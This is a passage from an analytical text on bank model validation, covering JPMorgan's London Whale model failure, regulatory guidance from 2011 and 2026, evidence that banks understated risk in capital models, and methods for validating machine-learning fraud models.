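Suppose a department completes 50 validations in a year and none leads to a change. If one model in five has a serious fault, and good validators would find and correct every one, the chance of such a year is 0.8^50, or about 0.001%, so the validators are almost certainly failing. If only one model in 20 has a serious fault, the chance is about 8%, and the models validated that year may have had no serious faults. To interpret the record, the bank needs an estimate of how often its models are faulty, which it could base, for instance, on models that failed after approval.

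Good validation can also make the record look worse, because developers who expect a thorough review will clean up the payment file before they submit the model, leaving the validator nothing to change. Conversely, a department that wants to appear influential can demand small changes to every model. The agencies' word "appropriately" excludes such changes, but somebody has to judge which changes are appropriate.

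### JPMorgan's new risk model in 2012

JPMorgan Chase had most of these arrangements on paper when a model review went badly wrong in January 2012. The bank's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out and traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. The press called Bruno Iksil, one of its traders in London, the London Whale because his positions were so large.

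The bank limited the office's value at risk, but the office exceeded its limit four days in a row that January, according to Metrick (2019) in *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*. The office was already developing a new model, and the bank temporarily raised its firmwide limit because it expected the new model to lower the reported figure, according to JPMorgan's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012). This put the reviewers in a difficult position, because if they rejected the model, the office would probably still be over its old limit when the temporary increase ran out.

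The developer was a mathematician in London who reported to a trader in the office. The bank's management task force, which reported in January 2013, found that he had never built a value-at-risk model before. On 23 January 2012 the trader e-mailed him to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes the task force as saying there was some evidence that the reviewers sped up as a result, and that they may have become more willing to overlook flaws. The office switched to the new model on 30 January.

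The reviewers belonged to a separate Model Review Group, which the bank called independent. They noticed that the model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets and that someone had to copy and paste data from one to the next. They called the process "error prone" and "not easily scalable", according to the task force's list of failings, which the consulting firm Calleam reproduces. They approved the model anyway, with an action plan for the office to automate the process, although they had no basis for thinking the office could do so in time.

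The reviewers had found another flaw. The portfolio included tranches, which are slices of a pool of credit risk that absorb losses in a set order. Some tranches rarely traded, and the model kept their prices the same from one day to the next instead of estimating them from similar tranches that did trade. A price that never moves has no volatility, so the model understated the risk. Kwak recounts that the reviewers asked for a correction but didn't make it a condition of approval. When they looked again after the losses, they found further errors and learned that the office had never automated the spreadsheets.

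One of these was in a formula for the relative change in a rate. The developer had meant to subtract the old rate from the new one and divide by their average. The spreadsheet instead divided by their sum:

intended: (new − old) / ((new + old) / 2)

actual: (new − old) / (new + old)

The intended formula divides the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but the actual one divides it by their sum, which is always twice the average. If a rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%, the intended formula gives a change of 9.5% and the actual one gives 4.8%, so one calculation by hand would have exposed the error. The error halved every change that passed through the formula and therefore halved the volatility that the model calculated from those changes.

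The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in March 2013 that the new model cut the office's value at risk from $132 million to $66 million. The task force thought the formula error had probably lowered the figure, but could not determine by how much or when the error had entered the spreadsheet. Although the error and the fall both involve a factor of two, the error may not explain the whole fall. The unchanging tranche prices also lowered the estimate, and the office had already expected a lower figure from the new method.

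A fall by half could have been right if the old model had overstated the risk. A back-test can distinguish between these possibilities. If daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution, a correct 99% value at risk is about 2.33 standard deviations from the average. Losses exceed half that distance, about 1.16 standard deviations, on about 12% of days. Over 250 past trading days, the bank would have counted about 31 days with losses above the new figure if the old figure was right, and two or three if the new one was.

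The task force found that the reviewers had required only limited back-testing and had not analyzed the results sufficiently. The reviewers also didn't compare the old model's results with the new one's, because they reasoned that the new model was more sophisticated and would therefore be more accurate. They assumed what the validation was supposed to establish. This was a failure of competence, while the e-mail was an attempt to weaken the reviewers' incentives and the forgotten action plan showed how little influence they had after approval.

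### What the model caused and what it failed to show

When JPMorgan announced a $2 billion loss on the portfolio in May 2012, experts disagreed about whether value at risk was an "innocent bystander" or a "willing accomplice", according to Risk.net's *JP Morgan's 'London whale' losses spark VAR debate*. The loss later grew to about $6.2 billion.

The traders chose the trades, not the model. The Senate subcommittee put the portfolio's net size at $51 billion at the end of 2011, before the new model was in use, so any losses on those positions would have occurred with either model. By the end of March 2012 the net size had reached $157 billion, and according to the bank's own account, the traders had finished most of this expansion by 23 March. During those eight weeks, the new model put the office back within its value-at-risk limit, so the office could add positions without asking for a higher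 limit.

The constraint's effect would have depended on whether the bank enforced it. The bank may not have, since it responded to the January breach by raising the limit. The subcommittee also counted more than 330 breaches of the office's various risk limits and advisory thresholds in the first four months of the year, and the traders continued. But the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, personally approved the temporary increase in the firmwide limit, and further requests for increases would have drawn his attention to the portfolio in February, before much of it had been built. The model probably made the loss larger, but nobody can say by how much.

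Even an accurate value-at-risk figure would not have shown the size of the danger, because it covers only one day. If positions stay the same and each day's result is independent, the old model's $132 million scales to $132 million × √60 over 60 trading days, or about $1 billion. Tripling that for the growth of the portfolio gives about $3 billion, half of the actual loss. The measure also does not include the difficulty of selling positions as large as Iksil's.

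In February, however, the bank's comprehensive risk measure, which estimates losses over a year, projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion. According to the subcommittee, a senior risk manager in the office dismissed the result as "garbage". Nobody in the office seems to have been as skeptical of the model that halved the reported risk, which is the asymmetry Kwak described.

JPMorgan also reported the misleading figure to investors. In April it reported an average first-quarter value at risk of $67 million for the office. In May it went back to the old model and restated the figure as $129 million.

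The task force's account has a weakness because management was reviewing itself. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, pointed out that the task force's views on Dimon matched his own conclusions about himself. The magazine CFO noted one mild criticism of Dimon, that he "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told". A report that focuses on spreadsheets and reviewers suits senior executives. But the bank had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing formula error, and the Senate's investigators reached similar conclusions about the model's approval.

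### Structure and rigor in the 2026 guidance

The agencies kept effective challenge when they replaced the guidance in 2026, but shortened it:

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Separation from development, well-designed pay and a supportive culture | Enough independence to stay objective |
| Competence | Modeling skills and familiarity with the business that uses the model | Appropriate expertise |
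| Influence | Explicit authority, stature and support from senior managers | Standing and influence to bring about any change |
| Signs of a good validation | Clear documentation, issues identified and management's response | Rigor and effectiveness of the review |
| Internal audit | Evaluates the validators' objectivity, competence and standing | Where it has a role, generally evaluates whether model risk practices are rigorous and effective |

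The agencies used to treat independence as one way to improve incentives, alongside pay and culture. They now treat it as a condition in its own right and no longer mention pay or culture. They also dropped the test of whether models were changed and the warning that users' challenges are one-sided, though they still welcome users' input.

In the most disputed change, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies write that the quality of validation depends on the rigor and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure". They still advise banks to assign clear responsibilities where development and validation groups have conflicting incentives.

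There is a good case for that sentence. A bank with four modelers can't give two of them a separate department, but each can check a model that a colleague built, and they may understand it better than an outsider would. Under the 2011 guidance, too, the test of independence was actions and outcomes. A separate department doesn't by itself ensure that errors are found. JPMorgan's Model Review Group was separate from the Chief Investment Office, but it approved a model without comparing it with the old one, even though the 2011 guidance had been in force for nine months.

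The rigor of a review is hard to observe in advance. A manager can easily see that a validator reports to the head of lending, but a careless review may come to light only when the loans default. Until then, someone has to judge whether the review was rigorous, and in a bank without separate reporting lines, that person may be the one who wants the model approved. Separate reporting lines matter most just before a launch, when they make it easier for a validator to raise unpopular objections.

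JPMorgan's experience also supports this side. The developer worked for a trader, who used him to put pressure on the reviewers. CFO reported that the task force found some risk managers in the office did not feel independent enough to challenge it. The separation protected the reviewers' salaries, but the business had still largely set their timetable by exceeding its limit.

The bank's own remedies were largely structural. JPMorgan's *Form 8-K* (2013) records that the board's review committee wanted clearer expectations for the "capabilities, stature, and independence" of risk staff. The committee recommended that the board's risk committee receive more systematic reports on model approval and agree to any hiring or firing of the chief risk officer. It also wanted internal audit to add staff with risk expertise and to audit the risk management function more systematically. JPMorgan was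 under consent orders from the Federal Reserve and the OCC, so these proposals partly reflect what the supervisors wanted.

JPMorgan's failure shows that separation is not enough for a rigorous review, but not that the same reviewers would have done better inside the Chief Investment Office, where the trader could have given them orders instead of sending messages through the developer. The words "rather than" are therefore too strong for a large bank. They are reasonable for the bank with four modelers, as long as the person who built a model has no say in a colleague's pay or promotion.

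A large bank that wants to move its validators closer to the business can still apply the test that the agencies dropped, by counting how often validation changed or stopped a model in the two years before the move and the two years after. The count could fall because developers now fix problems earlier, but then the approved models should also fail less often. If they don't, the validators have probably lost some of their independence.

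## Evidence on how well approved bank models perform

Outsiders can rarely learn how well a bank's approved scorecards or fraud models performed. They know more about the models that large banks use to calculate capital requirements, because supervisors collect the models' estimates and can compare them with later defaults and losses. Many of these models understated risk after approval, and several studies found this was worse at banks with little capital to spare.

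The models affect capital through risk-weighted assets. A bank multiplies each loan by a risk weight, adds up the results and needs capital equal to at least 8% of the total. A €100 loan with a weight of 50% therefore needs €4 of capital. Regulators set the weights under the simpler approach. A bank with an approved model instead estimates each borrower's probability of default, and sometimes also the share of the loan it would lose in a default. A formula turns these estimates into a weight, so a lower estimate reduces the capital the bank needs.

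### What inspectors found in models already in use

In 2016 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, began reviewing the models these banks used to calculate their capital requirements. Supervisors had already approved most of the models, though some inspections also covered changes awaiting approval. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. Inspectors recorded more than 5,800 findings, or about 29 per investigation, and rated about 30% of them as severe.

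For loans to consumers and small businesses, 67% of the investigations led to at least one severe finding about the default estimates. For loss-severity estimates, the figure was 95% of the investigations that examined them. Weak validation by the banks contributed to these problems. When the ECB reviewed general controls at 55 banks, validation accounted for 14 of the 45 findings, more than any other topic. Banks often lacked suitable thresholds for their back-tests, and some had not made validation organizationally independent.

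The ECB imposed at least one limitation in 74% of its 253 decisions. A limitation restricts how the bank may use a model or changes its results, for example by setting a minimum for loss estimates. The ECB estimated that these limitations, together with the model changes it approved, would raise risk-weighted assets for the models it investigated by 12%, or about €275 billion, which would require about €22 billion more capital at an 8% capital ratio.

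In its press release, the ECB (2021) attributed the increase to the fact that "the banks held more risks than they previously estimated", but the figure doesn't quite show that. Inspectors imposed limitations where a model might understate capital needs, so the limitations could only push the total up. Some limitations set minimums for loss estimates that nobody could check reliably, and the extra capital from these reflects uncertainty rather than a measured error. But the total leaves out most of the repairs that banks still had to make, and the models that some banks fixed or gave up before the inspectors arrived.

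The multipliers for trading models are better evidence of whether the models understate or overstate risk, because the ECB could raise or lower them. It reset them at 30 banks according to the number and severity of unresolved findings. The value-at-risk multiplier rose at 15 banks, fell at eight and stayed the same at seven. Some of these changes corrected differences between national supervisors, so they don't all reflect the quality of the models.

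The number of findings is also hard to interpret, because a bank can receive a finding for departing from a rule it had understood differently. In one ECB example, a portfolio grows over seven years from 500 borrowers with 25 defaults to 2,400 borrowers with 55. Under the rule, the bank should average the seven annual default rates, which gives 3.1%. In several investigations, the ECB's inspectors found that banks had instead divided all the defaults by all the borrowers, which in this example is 280 out of 10,300, or 2.7%. A statistician might defend this method because it counts every borrower equally, but it underestimates the average annual rate here because it gives more weight to the later years, when the portfolio was larger and the default rate was lower.

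### Predicted and actual defaults in Germany

Comparing models' estimates with later defaults tests the models in a way that doesn't depend on how anyone reads the rules. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied the 45 German banks that chose the model-based approach after it became available in 2007. They used Germany's central credit register, which records corporate loans of €1.5 million or more.

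These banks moved their portfolios to the new approach in stages, as supervisors approved the models. Before approval, a bank had to show that a model was suitable and that it had used the model internally for at least three years. Afterward, it had to validate the model every year. The banks also reported default probabilities for portfolios still awaiting approval, but those estimates did not affect capital. The researchers could therefore compare them with the same banks' estimates for approved portfolios, which did affect capital.

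From 2008 to 2012, the average estimated probability of default for loans under approved models was 1.8%, while between 2.1% and 3.0% of borrowers defaulted each year. For loans under models still awaiting approval, the average estimate was 2.6%, and between 1.9% and 2.6% defaulted. The recession can't easily explain the difference, because it affected both groups and the gap lasted through the recovery.

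The underestimates were largest, in proportion, for the borrowers that the banks considered safest. Behn and colleagues divided the loans under approved models into four equal groups:

| Reported default probability | Actual defaults as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100 unsecured loan, using estimates | Capital using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
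| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

If the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, 76% more than they had to hold. The safest group accounted for €24.4 billion of the increase.

The approved models were slightly better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default. They ranked borrowers well but underestimated their probability of default. A validator who mainly tested the ranking would have been satisfied.

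In a comparison of estimates for the same company in the same year, banks whose estimates affected their capital reported default probabilities 22% to 29% lower than banks whose estimates did not. Differences in which companies the approved models covered therefore cannot explain the gap.

### Misreporting or a winner's curse

Behn and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that banks used their discretion to lower their capital requirements. Their evidence that the banks knew about the higher risk comes from interest rates, which averaged 8.8% on loans under approved models and 7.9% on the others. A bank that believed its lower default estimates would not normally charge more. But the register doesn't record interest rates, so the researchers inferred them from repayments and company accounts, which they could do for only a small part of the sample. Interest rates also depend on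 competition and on a bank's costs.

A more innocent explanation is the winner's curse. Suppose three banks estimate a company's default probability at 1%, 2% and 3%, and the true figure is 2%. The bank with the 1% estimate offers the best terms and makes the loan, so the register records the 1% estimate. The banks' models are right on average, but their estimates for the loans they make are too low. A validator who tests the model on older loans won't see this bias, because it appears only when the bank uses the model to compete for customers.

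The timing of the errors fits the winner's curse. Loans made in the year after the reform had larger underestimates than loans made in the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Estimates for existing loans did not fall noticeably when those loans moved to the new approach. But the timing also fits deliberate underreporting, since a supervisor would notice a sudden cut in the estimates for existing loans more easily than a low estimate for a new one. The interest rates fit the winner's curse less well, because a bank that wins business with better terms should charge less.

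The supervisors who approved these models examined them one at a time and had much less data than the researchers. If a bank has 200 loans in the safest group and their true default rate is 0.53%, it will see no defaults in about a third of years. The researchers had almost 60,000 annual observations in that group. Supervisors also had no data on interest rates.

### Lower estimates at banks with less capital

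If banks lower their risk estimates to save capital, the banks with the least spare capital should do it most. In the German data, banks with lower capital ratios reported lower default probabilities for the same company in the same year. At banks with capital ratios above 16.7%, the underestimation disappeared and even reversed.

Plosser and Santos (2014) made a similar comparison for the United States in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*. They used supervisory data from 2010 to 2013 on 15 US and foreign banks and 14,870 large loans, each shared by several banks. For each loan, they compared a bank's default estimate with the median estimate of the reporting banks that shared it. On average, one bank's estimates were 25% below the median and another's were 69% above it.

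Banks with less capital relative to their risk-weighted assets tended to give lower default estimates. Across whole loan portfolios, the average estimate was about one percentage point lower at banks with weak capital positions than at banks with strong ones. For a typical loan in the sample, even a reduction of 0.7 percentage points, from 1.5% to 0.8%, cuts the risk weight from 90% to 75% and the required capital by a sixth.

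Plosser and Santos did not test the estimates against actual defaults, so the low estimates may have been the accurate ones. The median is also a weak benchmark, because on average only 2.4 banks reported an estimate for each loan. Some of the banks did not yet have permission to use their models to calculate capital requirements, although they could expect to need the same models later. Interest rates on new loans give the finding some further support, because default estimates from banks with less capital explained less of the variation in those rates. This suggests that these banks left relevant information out of their estimates.

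The German and US results conflict on which borrowers are most affected. Behn and colleagues found the most underreporting for safe borrowers and attributed it to the capital formula, under which a small cut in a low default probability saves a lot of capital. Plosser and Santos found that the link between weak capital and low estimates was strongest for risky borrowers. They attributed this to the same formula, because a bank must cut a high default probability by more to save the same amount. Since the formula has been used to explain opposite patterns, neither pattern gives that explanation much support. The link between capital and low estimates is better evidence because it appears in both countries.

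*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examines the trading value-at-risk figures that 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe disclosed between 2002 and 2013. It also counts exceptions, the days when trading losses exceeded the value-at-risk figure. An accurate 99% model should have about 0.63 exceptions per quarter, and the banks averaged 0.54 over the whole period. They averaged only 0.09 from 2002 to 2006 and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013, so the models were too cautious in those calmer years. During the crisis, from 2007 to 2009, the average was 1.52, which means the models were far too optimistic.

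A sudden crisis can cause exceptions even when a bank estimates its risk honestly, so Begley and colleagues compared banks with one another in the same quarter and with their own averages. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had about 1.2 more exceptions in the next quarter, more than twice the overall average. Greater risk-taking alone would not explain this increase, because an accurate estimate rises with the risk, but a model that became less accurate just as the bank lost money could.

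To separate these explanations, the researchers compared banks just below and just above the boundary between the green and amber zones. A bank with four exceptions in the past year has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, while a bank that has just crossed the boundary already faces much of the penalty. Banks just above it had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. The researchers argue that model quality is unlikely to change so sharply at a threshold regulators set. But exceptions come in clusters, so some of the difference may arise because banks that have just had their fifth are in the middle of a bad stretch.

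### How a low estimate gets through review

Developers can submit a biased estimate without lying or building a faulty model. Suppose a bank's true annual default rate is 3%, and its developers build five versions of a model, each with a defensible choice of data and method. The estimates are right on average, with independent errors that are typically half a percentage point. If the developers always submit the lowest estimate, it will average about 2.4%. With 20 versions, it will average about 2.1%.

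The validator receives one version, with good reasons for every choice in it. In a back-test on 2,000 loans, the 2.4% estimate would predict 48 defaults, but on average 60 would occur. That difference is close to the usual cutoff for statistical significance, so the model would pass about half the time. To see that the developers had chosen this version from several, the validator would need a record of the four they discarded.

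The developers may look harder for mistakes in high estimates than in low ones, as Kwak thought traders did, without thinking of this as manipulation. When a low estimate saves the whole bank money, senior managers also have less reason to support a validator who objects to it.

Banks have considerable room to choose methods that lower the risk their trading models report. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that reported risk differed systematically with a bank's simulation method, holding period and length of price history, and that banks with low equity chose less conservative methods. Begley and colleagues found that when a bank's equity was low, its reported value at risk followed past market volatility less closely. A validator could approve each of these choices separately without asking why they all lowered reported risk.

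Penalties after the fact were too weak to remove the incentive to understate risk. Under the rules in force during the study of trading losses, supervisors set a bank's capital requirement by multiplying its value at risk by 3 if it had few exceptions in a year and by up to 4 if it had ten or more. A bank that understated its value at risk by 25% would average about ten exceptions a year if its daily results followed a normal distribution. At the highest multiplier, its capital requirement would be 4 × 0.75 = 3 times its true value at risk, the same as for an honest bank with few exceptions. Until the exceptions accumulated, it would hold 25% less capital than the honest bank. The supervisor could also demand a better model. For default estimates, Plosser and Santos noted that there was no specified penalty.

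Raising capital requirements to compensate for errors in banks' risk models may not help. *Rational blinders* (Colliard, 2013) uses a theoretical model in which banks know more about their risk models than the regulator does. In this model, higher requirements reduce lending and lead more banks to adopt optimistic risk models.

### Why the results may not apply to other models

A bank gains when a capital model's estimate is too low. With many other models, it has no such incentive. If a fraud model misses stolen cards, the bank loses money, and if it blocks honest customers, they complain. A scorecard that underestimates defaults leads to bad loans, though the head of lending may still like it if bonuses depend on the amount lent.

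The German banks' estimates for portfolios awaiting approval were roughly accurate or slightly too high, which suggests that bank models can do well when a low estimate brings no immediate benefit. The approved models performed worse than the unapproved ones, but the data can't separate the effect of the review from the effect of the incentive, because approval also let the bank use the model to lower its capital requirement.

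The academic studies may also be less relevant now, because they cover periods that ended in 2012 or 2013 and regulators have since reduced banks' discretion. For example, the final Basel III standards no longer allow banks to use their own loss-severity models for some portfolios with few defaults.

### Findings as evidence that review works

The 5,800 European findings could be read as evidence that model review works, because inspectors found faults, limited the models' use and set deadlines for repairs. The ECB attributed the number of findings partly to the depth of its inspections, and partly to unclear rules and differences between countries. It concluded that banks could continue to use their models for capital purposes, with limitations where necessary.

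This evidence supports outside inspection more strongly than it supports the banks' own validators, who had access to the same models for years. Unlike a bank's own staff, the inspectors could compare models across 65 banks and had budgets that the banks could not cut. It would help to know how many of the inspectors' findings the banks' validators had already recorded, because that would show whether the banks' main weakness was in validation or in acting on its criticism.

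Even an accurate count of faults in approved models would not show how much validation helps. Suppose one bank's developers submit 1,000 models, of which 200 have serious faults, and the validators get 150 of them repaired. At another bank, only 50 of 1,000 models have serious faults, and the validators find none of them. Both banks end up using 50 seriously faulty models. A researcher who sees only the approved models can't tell that validation led to 150 repairs at the first bank and none at the second.

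No published study appears to have measured how independent validation affects model performance by comparing similar banks with and without it. Large banks that use models for capital all have to validate them, so there are no unvalidated large banks to compare them with. Smaller banks that choose to do more validation probably differ in other ways too, such as having better developers.

The US changes of 2025 and 2026 may allow a partial comparison, because national banks with up to $30 billion in assets got relief from annual validation six months before larger ones. If many of the smaller banks cut back on validation immediately, researchers could compare the errors in their loan-loss forecasts with those of banks just above $30 billion. But six months is a short gap, and the banks would have to disclose both their forecasts and how much validation they did. A single large bank could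 run an easier test by choosing at random which of its low-risk models get a full validation this year, then counting the failures in both groups over the next three years.

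## Machine-learning models that are opaque or often retrained

The validator of the loan scorecard could read its whole equation and work out which applicants it would refuse, but nobody can do that with many of the models banks use to detect stolen cards. Software derives the structure of these models from data, and the bank may replace them every week.

### From one equation to hundreds of trees

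A boosted-tree model adds up the results of many small decision trees. One tree in a fraud model might add 0.8 to a payment's score if the amount is above $500 and the customer has never used the device before. The software fits the first tree to past payments and each later tree to the errors that remain. The model in *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (Uddin, 2026) has 300 trees, each up to six levels deep. A tree of that depth can have 64 end points, so the model can contain up to 19,200 fitted values, compared with the scorecard's three.

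The data had 433 variables, which form almost 94,000 pairs. A single tree can combine up to six variables, so the validator can't check whether each combination makes economic sense.

Developers also discard many versions. They usually choose among fraud models by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen fraud gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate payment. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Uddin searched 27 combinations of settings each for the boosted trees and a neural network. If 27 versions all have a true AUC of 0.900 and a test measures each with an independent error of typically 0.005, the best will appear to have an AUC of about 0.910.

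The remedy is to run the final test on data that was not used to make the choice. Uddin does this for the models' settings but uses the test data to choose the cutoff score above which the bank acts on a payment. The study's results at that cutoff will therefore look slightly too good.

The 2026 guidance covers these models, since the Federal Reserve and the other agencies apply its principles to AI that is neither generative nor agentic. The agencies don't specify which interpretability measures or benchmark models can replace an evaluation of the theory behind a model, or how well a model should perform on those measures or against those benchmarks.

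Some British firms want to rely even less on understanding a model. According to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants thought that tracing how inputs lead to outputs was no longer tenable for increasingly complex AI. Several suggested more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. Firms have an interest in easier approvals, but they are right that reading 19,200 numbers would teach a validator little. But a test of outcomes covers only the conditions in the test data, which is a weakness of their proposal.

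### Models that people can still read

Developers can restrict a model so that people can understand it. In an additive model, each input has its own curve and the software adds up the results, so a validator can see everything a 20-input model does in 20 charts. A monotonic constraint makes the estimate move in only one direction as an input rises, so that, for example, an extra missed payment can never lower an applicant's estimated risk.

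A constraint can be wrong. Thieves often test a stolen card with a tiny purchase, so fraud may be common at $1 and at $900 but rare at $40. If developers force the model's risk score to rise with the amount, it will miss these test purchases. Bad data can also go unnoticed in a readable model. The false zeros in the scorecard's payment file would still produce a plausible curve for missed payments.

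A readable model may be only slightly less accurate. Jung and Bracke (2019) compared a complex model of mortgage risk with a simple one and found that both relied on much the same factors, with a few exceptions such as the importance of the interest rate. A validator could ask for the same comparison on a fraud model. If the boosted trees catch 8,050 of 10,000 frauds and a readable model catches 8,000, the boosted trees catch 50 more, saving the bank about $7,500 at $150 each.

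### Feature attribution and correlated inputs

For an opaque model, feature attribution divides a single prediction among the inputs. Suppose a model's average estimate is a 2% chance of fraud. The estimate is 10% given only that the device is new, 6% given only that the amount is large, and 30% given both. The new device adds 8 percentage points if it is considered first and 24 if it is considered second. SHAP, a popular method, averages the two and attributes 16 points to the device. The same calculation attributes 12 points to the amount, and together they account for the whole rise from 2% to 30%.

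Knowing how much each input contributes to a model's output helps a validator catch blunders. For example, if the largest contribution comes from a field that staff fill in only after a customer reports a fraud, the model depends on information that won't be available when the payment arrives.

The method has trouble with correlated inputs. To calculate the estimate "given only that the device is new", the software typically fills in the other inputs with values from other payments. This can create impossible cases, such as an account opened yesterday with a five-year average balance, and the model's arbitrary estimates for these cases affect the result. Cickovic and Serafino (2026), in *Explainability in machine learning*, conclude that attribution depends on strict data assumptions that rarely hold.

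The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025) presents a test of four methods for ranking a model's inputs by importance. The researchers knew the true importance of each input and applied the methods to four types of model. For both tree-based models, all four methods ranked an input second or third when it was really 35th. The slides conclude that these methods are likely to mislead banks about how a model behaves.

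The rankings may still describe the models correctly. For a linear model fitted to the same data, they stayed close to the true order. When four methods agree that the tree-based models rely on the 35th input, the models may really be using it as a stand-in for something more important. The validator would then have learned that the model depends on a weak substitute, but would be wrong to conclude that the input matters in the real world.

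Attribution also can't identify a factor that isn't an input. Cickovic and Serafino cite the Apple Card in 2019, when women appeared to receive lower credit limits than comparable men although gender was not an explicit input. To find that kind of difference, a validator has to compare the limits given to women and men.

Another way to measure importance is to remove a group of inputs and refit the model. When Uddin removed 34 inputs on links between accounts, the AUC fell by 0.0294. Removing 14 inputs on timing and amounts lowered it by 0.0046, and removing 21 on devices and identity raised it by 0.0010. This test only measures how well the remaining inputs can replace the missing ones, although Uddin calls it causal validation. Device data could be a strong sign of fraud and still make no difference here, because the account links contain much of the same information.

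### Where errors concentrate

A fraud model that misses 20% of frauds overall may miss a much larger share of one kind. The validator can search for such weak spots by fitting a small decision tree that predicts the model's errors. Suppose the tree picks out gift-card purchases under $50 from accounts less than a month old. The data contain 400 frauds of this kind, and the model missed 240 of them, or 60%.

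A search through many groups will also find some that look bad by chance. If the validator tests 500 groups at the usual 5% significance level, about 25 will fail even if the model is equally good everywhere. The validator should therefore check the gift-card result on another month's data before recording a finding.

The search can use only the data the bank records. If the model fails for customers who share a phone with a relative, and no field shows that they do, the model's errors on them will be spread across many groups. The search also misses frauds that nobody reported.

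### Small changes to the inputs

A tree-based model can give very different scores to payments of $499 and $501 if many of its trees split at $500. To look for such jumps, the validator changes each amount in a test file by 1% and counts how many decisions change. Decisions will often change for payments with scores near the cutoff, which matters little. But if a $2 difference lowers a score from 0.9 to 0.2, the validator has reason to examine the trees.

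Random changes are a weak test of a fraud model because thieves choose which changes to make. If each slightly altered purchase has an independent 5% chance of getting through, a thief who tries ten has about a 40% chance of at least one success. The PRA slides make the related criticism that firms often test models on clean data and then use them in noisy or adversarial conditions. The validator can also test the model on records with missing fields and on deliberate attempts to evade it.

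Stability alone doesn't make a model good. A model that gives every payment the same score passes this test perfectly.

### Calibrated uncertainty

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual outcomes, so that about 30% of payments with a 30% score turn out to be fraudulent. Like the scorecard, a model can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. Because fraud is rare, developers often add artificial examples of it to the training data, as Uddin recommends. If 3.5% of real payments are fraudulent and the developers raise that share to half in the training data, a payment with a true fraud probability of 10% will get a score of about 75% unless they correct for the change.

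For a model that estimates an amount, such as a house price, the validator can attach a range to each estimate. If 90% of estimates for 1,000 recent sales were within $40,000 of the sale price, the bank can report each new estimate with a range of plus or minus $40,000. This method, a simple form of conformal prediction, works for any model as long as new houses resemble the old ones. The 90% is an average across all houses, so the range might contain the price for 97% of apartments and 55% of farms.

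A model's error rate is itself uncertain. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) shows how to account for this, using a model that detects weld defects in X-ray images. The model correctly classified all 60 test images that had one serious type of defect. The paper's formula still gives an expected error rate of 3/64, or about 4.7%, because it starts with equal weight on each of four possible answers. The paper then converts the error rates into costs and compares automatic inspection, human inspection and a mix of the two.

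A bank could use the same calculation to decide which fraud alerts to send to staff. It would need a better estimate of human performance, since Di Francesco and colleagues assume that inspectors never make mistakes. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but chose it to compare the model with the best possible human performance.

### A fraud model tested on later payments

A random holdout sample comes from the same weeks as the payments the model was trained on, and may involve the same criminals. A back-test on later payments avoids this.

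Uddin ran both tests on 590,540 card transactions, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. For the second, the models learned from the earliest 75% and faced the latest 25%. The neural network was of a type called LSTM, designed for sequences of events:

| Model | AUC, random sample | AUC, later data | Wrongly ranked pairs, random sample | Wrongly ranked pairs, later data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.9205 | 0.8579 | 8.0% | 14.2% |
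| Boosted trees | 0.9021 | 0.9004 | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Weighted average of both | 0.9289 | 0.8898 | 7.1% | 11.0% |

A "wrongly ranked pair" is a fraudulent payment and an honest one where the honest one gets the higher score. The neural network produced almost 80% more of these errors on later data than on the random sample. The order of the models also reversed, so a bank relying on the random sample would have ranked the boosted trees last, although they did best on later data.

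The reversal is good evidence that random samples can mislead, and Uddin found the same ranking with other splits of the data. It is weaker evidence that boosted trees degrade less over time than neural networks in general, because it comes from one data set and one design of each model. Some of the study's other figures are inconsistent. Uddin reports that the boosted trees caught 81.3% of frauds and that 76.7% of their alerts were correct. Those rates imply an F1 score (a combination of the two) of 0.79, but the study reports 0.56.

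Uddin proposes that banks require an AUC of at least 0.85 on later data. This minimum is based on the neural network's own result of 0.8579, so it is not an independent standard for judging that model. A bank would do better to base the minimum on how much missed fraud it can tolerate.

The models in this test were trained once and never refit, so the decline shows how much worse a model can get without refitting. To test a model that the bank plans to refit every week, the validator can replay the past year, refitting the model each week on the data available at the time and testing it on the next week's payments.

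### Approving a weekly retraining procedure

A bank that retrains its fraud model every Sunday uses 52 versions a year. If each Tier 1 validation takes 400 hours, validating every version of this one model would take 20,800 hours a year, the work of about 14 validators. Each validation would also finish long after the bank had replaced that version.

Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, argue that model risk management assumes a model will stay stable between reviews, and that continuous retraining breaks this assumption by design. Their criticism applies to an approval of one fixed version. A bank can instead have its validators examine the retraining procedure and approve in advance the changes it may make. They might set these limits:

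| Allowed without a new review | Returns to the validators |
|---|---|
| Refitting on the latest 12 months of payments | A new data source or a different period |
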